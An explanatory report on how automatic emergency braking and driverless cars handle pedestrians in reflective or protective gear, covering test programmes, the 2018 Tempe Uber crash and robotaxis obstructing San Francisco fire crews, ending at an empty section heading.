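In its standard test, IIHS dresses adult and child dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Before the clothing study, the Forester had earned the highest rating, "superior", for avoiding pedestrians at night, and the CR-V had earned "advanced". Buyers could not tell from the CR-V's rating that the car would fail to respond to a dummy in a reflective jacket.

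Dummies in US federal tests and in those of Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, probably also wear non-reflective clothes, since AAA calls its own dummy "industry-standard" and describes its usual clothes as non-reflective. Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian* describes tests with people crossing the road and walking along it, some of them in daylight and at night. According to Auto.cz, the programme greatly expanded its range of scenarios in 2026 but did not add differences in clothing.

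ADAC says neither the law nor recognised test programmes such as Euro NCAP require cars to respond to people in high-visibility clothing. Automatic braking for pedestrians became compulsory for new registrations in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX, but a car can meet that rule and still fail to brake for someone in workwear. A brief search found no US requirement covering high-visibility clothing either, and AAA has asked regulators there to add it to their tests.

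Testing with a narrow choice of clothing may contribute to the problem. Kidd and Spivey warn that strict specifications for dummies, meant to ensure that sensors register them as people, may encourage manufacturers to design systems too closely around those specifications. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, makes a similar point in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*. He says that carmakers have become better at passing the standard tests over more than a decade, but that their cars do less well outside them.

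The Tesla Model Y in the German tests was among the five cars that failed to detect the child in reflective clothing. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reports that a later-release 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to pass the agency's new pass/fail tests of driver assistance. The two cars may have had different equipment or software, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but passing one set of scenarios gives limited assurance about another.

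Adding one reflective outfit to official tests would help, but manufacturers could then tune their systems to that outfit. It would be better to choose from a range of vests, workwear and turnout gear without announcing the choice. Testers would also need enough runs with each outfit to distinguish a real weakness from chance, which would make the programme slower and more expensive.

Honda and Mazda responded to the IIHS study in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025). Honda called the tests "non-standard" and said it would analyse the results to improve future models. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with particular attention to pedestrians at night. Neither company disputed the results, explained the failures or promised to update cars already on the road. A brief search found no replies from manufacturers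 to the AAA or ADAC tests.

Kidd, AAA and ADAC still recommend reflective clothing because it makes people much easier for human drivers to see. This advice makes sense while a driver is responsible for every car with PAEB. A road worker who removed the strips would lose a known benefit with human drivers for a possible benefit with some braking systems, and cannot know which system is approaching.

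## From an uncertain detection to a decision to brake

In some of the track tests, a car braked too late or not at all, even though its software had detected something and warned the driver about the dummy. Designers put several checks between a detection and the brakes because a car that stopped for every uncertain detection would often brake for shadows and reflections. If the software is uncertain about a person in unusual gear, those checks can use up the time the car needs to stop.

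### How software filters weak detections

The simplest check is a confidence threshold, but some false positives still pass it. If a driving system examines the road ten times a second and falsely detects a person in 1 percent of frames, acting on every detection would cause 360 false alarms an hour.

Designers can make the car wait until tracking confirms the detection. For example, the software might respond only to an object that appears in at least three of the last five frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that a false detection passes this test is

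P = 10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

which leaves roughly one false alarm every three hours. The rule hardly affects a person whom the detector finds in 95 percent of frames, since that person passes 99.9 percent of the time. But someone it finds in 60 percent of frames passes only 68 percent of the time, and otherwise the car has to keep waiting.

Real errors are often correlated from one frame to the next. A reflection can last for many frames and pass the test. If reflective strips confuse the detector in one frame, they will probably confuse it in the next, so waiting may not help it find the firefighter.

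The software also checks whether the object's predicted path crosses the car's. It estimates velocity from the change in position between two moments,

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

and projects the object forward. The category can change this prediction, because software may expect a vehicle to follow its lane but a pedestrian to cross it. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong path, and an object with no earlier positions has no measured velocity at all.

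### What a second of doubt costs

Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) is 25 metres from a person standing in its lane. It takes 0.3 seconds to process the data and apply the brakes, then slows at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

d = vt + v² / (2a) = 11.1 × 0.3 + 11.1² / (2 × 6) ≈ 13.6 metres.

If the software brakes immediately, the car stops with more than 11 metres to spare. If it spends one further second deciding whether the object is real, the car covers another 11.1 metres and stops about 0.3 metres short. With 1.2 seconds of doubt, only 8.3 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the person at

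√(11.1² − 2 × 6 × 8.3) ≈ 4.8 m/s,

or about 17 km/h. An extra fifth of a second turns a narrow escape into a collision at that speed because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. At 50 km/h, the speed of the car approaching the firefighter, the same calculation allows only about a third of a second of doubt.

The car can slow gently while the detection is still uncertain. If it slows at 2 m/s² during those 1.2 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops about 3.5 metres short of the person. If the detection proves false, the car has lost only about 9 km/h. A sensible design would therefore use a low threshold for gentle slowing and a higher one for emergency braking.

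### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

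| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
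| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash, so the failure came after detection. The system at times labelled her "other", meaning an unknown object, but never a pedestrian.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when predicting her path. She was walking steadily towards the SUV's lane, but after most changes the software treated her as a new, stationary object. Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up some history of her positions, the prediction was wrong. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software gave each recognised type of road user a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane, so the software predicted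 that Herzberg would pass beside the SUV.

The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

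At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round an object it had classified as static. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer clear, and it detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver time to take over, but it did not alert her when this delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test vehicle, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

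After the delay, the system could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. It had slowed from about 72 km/h mainly because it was approaching a planned turn.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Stopping in that distance required braking at roughly 8.4 m/s², but the system could brake at no more than 7 m/s². It also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. Even if braking had begun immediately, the SUV would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed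 would have been about 37 km/h. These estimates ignore the slight slowing already under way, but they suggest that the wrong path prediction during the previous four seconds was the more serious failure.

### The bicycle, the software and the safety driver

The bicycle may have contributed to the changing labels. It added a metal frame and two wheels to Herzberg's outline, and "bicycle" was a correct label for part of what the sensors recorded. But nobody has published a comparison using the same software and a person without a bicycle, so its effect is unknown. NTSB's account of the misclassification is also unclear. In one passage it says the software didn't label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians and that their location affected only the goal it assigned them.

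Later tests suggest that the crash was avoidable despite the bicycle. Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact time, early enough to prevent the collision. This was Uber's own simulation, and it doesn't show which of the many changes to the software mattered most.

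Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The two companies believed that their radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from both systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. In many cases the car didn't have to stop, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it doesn't show how the bicycle affected detection. Better evidence on that comes from a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, in which a standard Volvo of the same model approached a dummy pushing a bicycle and either avoided the collision or greatly reduced its speed.

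The safety driver could have prevented the crash despite these software failures. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety practices and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

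After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to predict that some pedestrians would cross between crosswalks. It also removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking even when this could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but this is weak evidence about faster or more varied driving, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

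Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors, so the crash offers no evidence about reflective clothing. It is more relevant to people who carry loads or whose outlines change. Software could also switch its label for a firefighter dragging a hose between "pedestrian" and "other" as she bends and stands. If it discarded her tracking history at each switch, it would have the same difficulty predicting her path.

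### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Class-independent obstacle detection could stop a car for someone whom the classifier cannot recognise. One method divides the road into small cells and uses lidar to estimate whether each is occupied. The software first removes points that belong to the road surface, then combines evidence from successive scans. If p is the probability of occupancy suggested by one scan, it updates the cell by

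L_new = L_old + log(p / (1 − p)),

where L is the logarithm of the odds that the cell is occupied. Starting from even odds, three scans that each suggest a 70 percent chance raise the combined probability to about 93 percent, provided their errors are independent.

Stereo cameras offer another way to detect unknown obstacles. They photograph the road from two positions and measure how far each feature shifts between the images. The distance is

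Z = fB / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. With f at 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 25 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. An error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about a metre, and at 50 metres the same error changes it by about 4 metres. A plain dark coat gives the software few features to match. Horizontal reflective bands may help little, because any point along a band looks much like the next.

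A learned occupancy map uses a neural network to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. It can estimate surfaces that the sensors record only partly, but it depends on training data, so an unfamiliar person can still cause errors. *VoxDet* (2025) includes results for two older lidar methods whose predicted occupied space overlapped the correct space by 53.58 and 47.35 percent overall. For space labelled "person", the overlap was 0.07 and 0.00 percent. These networks may have marked people as occupied space under another label, which would be enough for the car to brake. But people fill so little of a street that a network could miss them entirely with almost no effect on its overall score.

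*Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) reports that simply replacing every label with "object" is ineffective in existing 3D detectors, and proposes using knowledge from ordinary images to help find unfamiliar objects. *LOC* (2025) notes that networks trained on a fixed list of classes are often overconfident, which is the problem Koopman describes. In *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), Mohan, Hindel and colleagues instead train a network to estimate how much evidence it has for each class. Little evidence for any known class suggests an unknown object.

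These methods still make many errors. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an occupancy network separated unknown objects from familiar ones. Within a radius of 1.2 metres, the network scored 65.5 percent on a measure where random guessing scores 50. Labelling each pixel as normal or unusual also produces many false positives around the edges of objects, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). If the car braked for every false positive, its passengers and the drivers behind it would face frequent needless stops.

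Software has difficulty separating low objects from the road. If it models the road as a flat surface and misjudges the slope by one degree, its estimate of the road's height is off by about half a metre at 30 metres. That error could hide a person lying down or make bare tarmac look like an obstacle. Ming, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *LOGOS*, explain that software which classifies lidar points tends to treat low objects as ground, while methods that divide the road into cells fail where points are sparse. They studied kerbs, gravel and potholes, which are much smaller than people, so the problem should begin further away for a crawling firefighter. Thin objects can also fall between laser beams. At 50 metres, beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 centimetres apart, so they can miss a hose or the end of a ladder.

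A moving person also leaves less evidence at any one point. Someone walking, with a body about 30 centimetres deep, covers a given point on the road for only about 0.2 seconds, so a lidar scanning ten times a second may record that point as occupied only twice. The software can require less evidence, but that increases false stops. Tracking occupied cells as a moving group is better, though it becomes difficult when people stand close together.

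The Tempe crash shows why detecting presence is not enough. Uber's system already had a category for unknown objects, and it used lidar data to put Herzberg in that category 5.2 seconds before impact. But the software treated such objects as static. If a car responds to an unknown object only when it comes within 1.5 metres of the car's centreline, a person walking at 5 km/h will reach the centreline 1.1 seconds later. A car on course to hit the person there at 40 km/h is only 12 metres away when it starts to respond, and it needs 13.6 metres to stop.

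When someone is approaching the lane, the car therefore also needs to measure their movement and keep the record of it when their label changes. Evidence on people in gear is missing here too. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that lidar detection of unexpected objects is relatively underexplored, and that researchers usually test it by treating rare or excluded classes from ordinary driving datasets as unknown.

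### Predicting when a detector has missed someone

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks, while the car is driving, whether the detector is likely to have failed. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes one designed to identify images in which a detector has missed a person. The monitor examines the detector's internal activity rather than the boxes it reports, so it can raise a warning even when the detector reports nothing.

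The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from inside YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The other comes from DINO, a large vision network that learned general visual patterns without human labels. Zimmermann and colleagues trained additional networks to convert both descriptions into lists of 64 numbers, e_d and e_w, and to make the lists similar when YOLOv8 had found everyone. The safety score is

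s = (e_d · e_w) / (|e_d| |e_w|),

which measures the angle between the two lists. A score near 1 suggests that the detector has worked properly, and a lower score suggests a miss. The monitor accepts an image if its score exceeds 0.843, equivalent to an angle of less than about 33 degrees.

They trained the monitor on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed even one person. They then tested the monitor on 2,693 other images containing 10,777 people. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly reject about 5 percent of images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

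YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people without the monitor and 84.5 percent in the images that the monitor accepted. A simpler monitor that used only DINO reached 69.1 percent, so comparing the two descriptions seems to help. The figure rose because the monitor rejected many images in which the detector had missed people, not because the detector found more of them. In the accepted images, about 15 percent of the people were still undetected.

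The improvement was much smaller in unfamiliar conditions. In images of rain, snow and fog, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across six collections that also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85 percent on both familiar and novel images in their conclusion, but their results support that figure only for the familiar ones. Drawings and tattoos matter little for driving, but the weather result suggests the monitor may also help less in smoke or spray.

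The monitor also doesn't show where the missed person is, so the car cannot tell whether anyone is in its path. A missed pedestrian far away on the pavement triggers the same warning as a missed firefighter in the lane. If 5 percent of safe frames trigger a false warning and the monitor checks ten frames a second, the car would receive a false warning about every two seconds, which is far too often for emergency braking. The car could slow down when several warnings occur close together, or check whether lidar has found an obstacle that the camera missed.

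Zimmermann and colleagues have not tested the monitor on driving data or measured its delay. Running both YOLOv8 and DINO adds considerable computation, which they suggest reducing by checking only some video frames. Each skipped frame would postpone a warning, and at 40 km/h a half-second delay uses up 5.6 metres of stopping distance.

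## Driving near firefighters at emergency scenes

A driverless car that detects a firefighter and stops in time can still obstruct the fire crew if it stops on a hose or in front of a fire engine. Driverless cars have done both in San Francisco, and the fire crews' reports are the most direct public evidence of how such cars behave near firefighters. These reports are harder to interpret than a track test because nobody controlled the conditions and the companies rarely publish what their cars detected.

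### What the car should do

The car should recognise an emergency scene before it can make out individual people. A fire engine is large and its flashing lights are visible from far away. Cones, flares, smoke, hoses and people standing in the road are also clues. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the detector scored zero for police officers more than 30 metres away, so the engine may be the first thing the car identifies correctly.

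Early recognition lets the car slow gently. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and should stop 20 metres short of the engine. If it takes one second to recognise the scene and then slows at 2 m/s², it needs

d = 20 + 13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 2) ≈ 82 metres.

If the software reacts only when it detects a firefighter 30 metres ahead, and again takes one second to react, the car has to brake at about 6 m/s² to stop just short of her.

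The car's best choice is usually to turn off before it reaches the scene. In June 2023, two driverless cars stopped facing each other in the only open lane beside a parked fire engine and ladder truck. The officer who described this in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence*, a file of crews' reports from April 2022 to August 2023, suggested programming the cars to go round the block, as most people do. If a car can't turn off, it should stop outside the scene and leave room for more engines to arrive. When a firefighter or police officer signals it to move, it should do so, even through a red light.

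California law already requires some of this from human drivers. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented the rules to the state commission that regulates robotaxi services. Nicholson was San Francisco's fire chief. Drivers must give way to an emergency vehicle with lights and sirens. They must not drive over a fire hose, stop in an intersection, or stop within 15 feet (4.6 metres) of a fire station's driveway. Failing to give way carries a $490 fine and a point on the driver's licence.

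### When stopping is the wrong response

Understanding AI's 2023 analysis *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* explains that Waymo and Cruise cars stopped and waited for instructions when the software was unsure of a situation. (Cruise has since stopped running robotaxis.) On most streets, this briefly delays other drivers, but at a fire, crews may need the spot where the car has stopped.

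Early on 14 July 2023, flames were coming out of a top-floor window of an occupied apartment building when a ladder truck arrived. According to the San Francisco Fire Department, a Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road and was blocking both places where the truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then moved to the far side of the street and started work without the ladder. A month later, at what was only a building alarm, another Cruise car stopped within 3 metres of the back of a ladder truck, so the crew could not have pulled out their portable ladders.

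Hoses are difficult because a car can drive over them. A large hose is about 8 centimetres thick, so the software may detect it and still treat it as safe to cross. In June 2022, a driverless car stopped in front of several pressurised hoses, then drove over them, accelerating to 10 to 15 mph. It may have detected the hoses and treated them as safe to cross, though it could have stopped for another reason. In a protest letter reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the city warned that driving over a hose in use can seriously injure firefighters. A car that stops on a hose can also pinch it and reduce the flow of water.

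Flashing lights seem to have kept some self-driving cars from moving. In June 2023, a Waymo car stopped on a freeway as a fire engine approached with its lights on, and the crew switched them off so that the car would move. In August, a police officer turned off his warning lights and moved the patrol car that was protecting a fire crew, so that a Cruise car could turn into another street. Stopping for flashing lights makes sense when a fire engine needs to pass from behind. If the software applied the same rule to a parked engine, the car could wait as long as the lights stayed on.

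Moving away after a stop also carries risk. In May 2023, a Cruise car sat behind a fire chief's vehicle for 20 minutes, then pulled into the next lane and narrowly missed a firefighter who was putting equipment back on an engine. A car that has stopped in a bad place therefore needs to check for people again before it leaves, and may need someone to guide it out.

### The Hayes Street incidents of January 2023

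Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes a firefighter's report of 22 January 2023 about a driverless car that kept rolling into a fire scene on Hayes Street and seemed about to run over the hoses. The firefighter shouted at it twice and banged on the hood, then smashed a window, and the car stopped. The city's protest letter identifies it as a Cruise car and dates the incident to 21 January.

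The car may have failed to detect the firefighter. If the firefighter was standing directly in front, the car's continued movement would be strong evidence of this. But a person can bang on a hood from the side, where the car might detect them and still calculate that its path is clear. The software may also have detected everyone correctly without recognising that the street was closed. Or it may have recognised the closure and been creeping forward to find a way out. We can infer little from the shouting, since a car without software for spoken commands would ignore it whether or not it had detected the firefighter.

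It seems most likely that the car misunderstood the scene. If it had recognised a working fire, it should have stayed out, whether or not it detected this firefighter. The report doesn't rule out that it also failed to detect the firefighter.

Two days later, a crew was putting out a fire on the pavement at Laguna and Hayes streets. Their engine stood in the middle of the street with all its emergency lights on. The San Francisco Fire Department records that a Cruise car approached rapidly and stopped between the engine and the crew, on top of their hose. An officer spoke to a Cruise operator through the car's intercom, and it took another five minutes to move the car. Nobody was hurt and the crew reported no damage.

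This car stopped, so it had probably detected the crew, the engine or some other obstacle. Its rapid approach suggests that it recognised the scene late, and it may not have recognised the hose as something to avoid. It stopped in a poor place, but the report doesn't establish whether the software selected that position or braked as soon as its confidence dropped.

The cars' records could probably explain both incidents. Investigators would need to know whether the software was tracking each firefighter, how it classified them and predicted their paths, and whether it marked the hose as an obstacle. They would also need any instructions from remote staff, since a person may have told the car to continue. The NTSB used this kind of data to reconstruct the Tempe crash. Cruise told Mission Local that it was constantly improving its technology, but its published reply did not explain either incident.

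### Which reports suggest a missed person

Several other reports describe close encounters with firefighters on foot. Some involve spotters, who stand in the road to guide a reversing fire truck and hold back traffic. The last column gives the most likely explanation, based only on the crew's account.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Two Waymo cars drove fast towards a crew at a fallen tree and stopped a few feet away | Late response, cause unclear |
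| 12 June | A Cruise car drove towards an officer who was stopping traffic, and the officer moved away | Missed person or ignored signal |
| 22 June | A Waymo car stopped for spotters, then twice moved to go round them | Misunderstood scene |
| 28 June | A Waymo car stopped for a firefighter who was protecting a hose, then crept forward | Misunderstood scene |
| 2 July | A Waymo car stopped for spotters, then lunged forward and nearly hit one | Lost track or poor decision to move |
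| 13 July | A Cruise car passed close to a spotter without slowing | Missed person or wrong prediction |

In three of these cases, the car first stopped for people, so it had very probably detected them. The 13 July case is the one where the car is most likely to have failed to detect someone. The car never slowed, and the spotter got out of the way after realising that it was not going to stop. But the software might have detected the spotter and predicted that they would be clear of the lane in time.

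In the 12 June case, all the human drivers stopped for the officer, but the Cruise car distracted a firefighter who was helping to guide the engine backwards, and the engine hit a parked car. The reports in the table don't describe what anyone was wearing. Crews returning from a call might have been in full turnout gear or station clothes, so it is unclear whether gear contributed.

Better detection of firefighters would not have prevented two other failures. In March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and warning boards into a fallen trolley wire, which they dragged for half a block. The fire crew had already arranged for the power to be cut off. During a training exercise in April, a Cruise car stopped at a line of traffic cones, then drove past them and through the water from a hose.

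### How common the problem was

Fire crews wrote about 50 reports of interference by driverless cars in the first seven months of 2023, according to Nicholson and colleagues. The reports described cars blocking crews' journeys and fire stations, driving into operations, making contact with or narrowly missing people and equipment, and driving unpredictably nearby. The city had received almost 600 reports of driverless-car incidents of all kinds since the service began, and officials thought these were only a fraction of the total.

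Understanding AI compared more than 60 reports from 2023 with over 4 million miles of driving in the city, which gives less than one report per 60,000 miles. This is a helpful sense of scale, but most of those miles were nowhere near a fire. A better measure would be

interference rate = scenes where a car interfered / scenes that cars encountered.

Nobody seems to have published how many emergency scenes the cars encountered. Sixty cases of interference would be 1 percent of 6,000 scenes, but 10 percent of 600.

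The number of incidents is uncertain too. The released file describes some events twice, but senior officers noted that crews had not reported many others. The accounts can also contain mistakes. After a bus fatally injured a pedestrian in August 2023, a fire department memo said two Cruise cars had blocked two lanes and delayed the ambulance. Cruise showed a video to Understanding AI in which both cars were in the same lane and other traffic was passing them. However, one of the cars was stuck for more than six minutes. The department later said its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise.

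There are no comparable figures for human drivers. Two emergency doctors told Understanding AI that people often get in the way of ambulances. The author guessed that driverless cars were the bigger nuisance, partly because people don't usually freeze for minutes at a time.

### NHTSA's letter and the response

In its letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. It said the vehicles had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases and told developers to concentrate on the problem immediately.

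That list does not include failures to recognise firefighters. A car can detect every firefighter and still block their path, so the letter is evidence of poor driving at emergency scenes but almost no evidence about whether cars recognise people in protective gear. It also contains no incident counts, company names or individual cases, so readers cannot check how often each failure occurred.

Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* describes Waymo as the letter's obvious target. Waymo declined to comment, and NHTSA had not yet opened an investigation into the issue. The letter promised meetings with developers by the end of July. There seems to be no public account of what the developers proposed at them or what NHTSA accepted.

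NHTSA was also trying to speed up the introduction of driverless vehicles. Its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* presents the letter alongside efforts to remove regulations and draft the first major federal safety guidance since 2017. On 30 July, the agency invited comments on that guidance, including on remote assistance and encounters with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). In the same announcement, it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines, electronic exclusion zones and enforceable performance standards.

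Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo's fleet has grown fivefold, to nearly 4,000 cars, and that the company says its cars cause 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Crash statistics don't count blocked fire engines, so that claim could be true even if the cars still obstruct fire crews. If each car drove 100 miles a day and interfered as often per mile as the San Francisco cars did in 2023, fire departments would write about six reports a day. Waymo's current rate may be very different, but even a lower rate can produce more incidents as the fleet grows.

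City officials have remained critical. On 14 September, the San Diego City Council passed a resolution supporting new federal requirements and asking the state for more local control, as KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports. A Waymo manager called the resolution premature. The same day, an empty Waymo car held up a fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway in Austin, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*, which relies on a hotel guest's video.

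California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further than NHTSA, restricting Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing on 11 November (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them and said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

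Waymo then filed two recalls with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall usually means a software change. One recall covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the correction in late November. The other covers intersections where a person is directing traffic, and Waymo had already updated its software for these that month. This recall followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. News reports of the recall leave open whether the car failed to detect the officer, misread a signal or wrongly predicted the officer's movement. Waymo doesn't appear to have published any measurement of how much the update helped.

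### Recognising a responder's gestures

One common method for reading hand signals finds a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in each camera frame and tracks them for a second or two, because a raised palm and part of a wave can look the same in a single frame. A neural network then classifies the movement, for example as "stop", "come forward" or "no signal". Firefighters' bulky sleeves and tools make the joints harder to find. The software must also decide whether the person is directing traffic, and whether the signal is meant for its own car or the one beside it.

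Clothing and surroundings help because most people who move their arms near a road are not directing traffic. Suppose the software recognises 95 percent of real signals and wrongly reports a signal from 1 percent of other people. On an ordinary street, perhaps one person in 500 is directing traffic. The probability that a reported signal is real is then

P = (0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 0.16.

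If one in three uniformed people beside a fire engine is directing traffic, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.98. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the car labels someone a firefighter or just a pedestrian. Without the uniform and the engine as evidence, it would be reasonable for cautious software to ignore the signal.

The San Francisco reports describe several failed attempts to direct cars by hand. In April 2023, an officer waved his arms and walked towards a Cruise car to make it go round a fire engine. The car eventually moved forward to within 2 metres of the engine's rear step, where it was even more in the way. In February, a police officer at a house fire told a Waymo car to stay, then put a lit flare in front of it. Mission Local reports that the car kept inching towards a hose until officers managed to put it in park.

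Waymo's November 2026 recall over intersections where a person directs traffic suggests the problem has continued. No one seems to have published how often a robotaxi correctly follows a firefighter's or police officer's gestures.

Officers sometimes signal with their vehicles instead of their hands. The highway patrol vehicles in the November incident were conducting a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police car because its lights were on. The Waymo car tried to pass and stayed back only after several officers had blocked it with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The car had to interpret the movement of the police vehicles over several seconds, so a better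 detector for people would not have helped.

### Remote assistance and manual control

A remote assistant can look at a stuck car's camera images and suggest a path. This should help at a fire, where a person can immediately recognise a hose or an angry firefighter, but crews often had to wait. The table gives some of the wait times in the San Francisco Fire Department reports.

| Date in 2023 | Company | Situation | Time |
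|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Cruise | Stopped on a hose | 5 minutes after speaking to the operator |
| 20 April | Cruise | Inside a fire scene | 8 to 10 minutes after contact |
| 5 June | Waymo | Blocking a fire station | More than 2 minutes |
| 7 June | Waymo | Blocking the same station | More than 8 minutes |
| 5 August | Waymo | Between a burning car and an engine | 25 minutes for the company to respond |

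These delays are crews' estimates, and we can't work out a typical delay from them because nobody writes a report when a car moves promptly. The delays are still long for a fire department. Nicholson and colleagues say that a fire can double in size in one minute.

Part of the delay came from the number of people involved. A firefighter might have to reach customer service, who would contact a remote adviser, who might then send someone to the scene. A police officer directing traffic can't safely leave an intersection to have that conversation about one car. Nicholson and colleagues also report that when the city reviewed sample incidents with the two companies, both acknowledged mistakes by remote advisers.

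Remote staff could not always move the car either. Waymo representatives told crews several times that they could not reverse a car or that a technician had to come. On 29 April 2023, a representative refused to let a firefighter move a car blocking a narrow street. Axios suggests that companies could employ more remote staff, which would shorten waiting times but would not by itself let staff control the car.

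Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief, asked for a way to take manual control of a stuck car and a way to speak to its operator without leaning through the window. Waymo told Understanding AI that firefighters could already take control and that it was testing audio alerts that could be heard outside the car. At the burning car on 5 August, the crew manually drove the Waymo car out of the way before the company's staff arrived. Cruise preferred crews to telephone, but the department did not give its firefighters mobile phones.

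### Sending closure notices to the fleet

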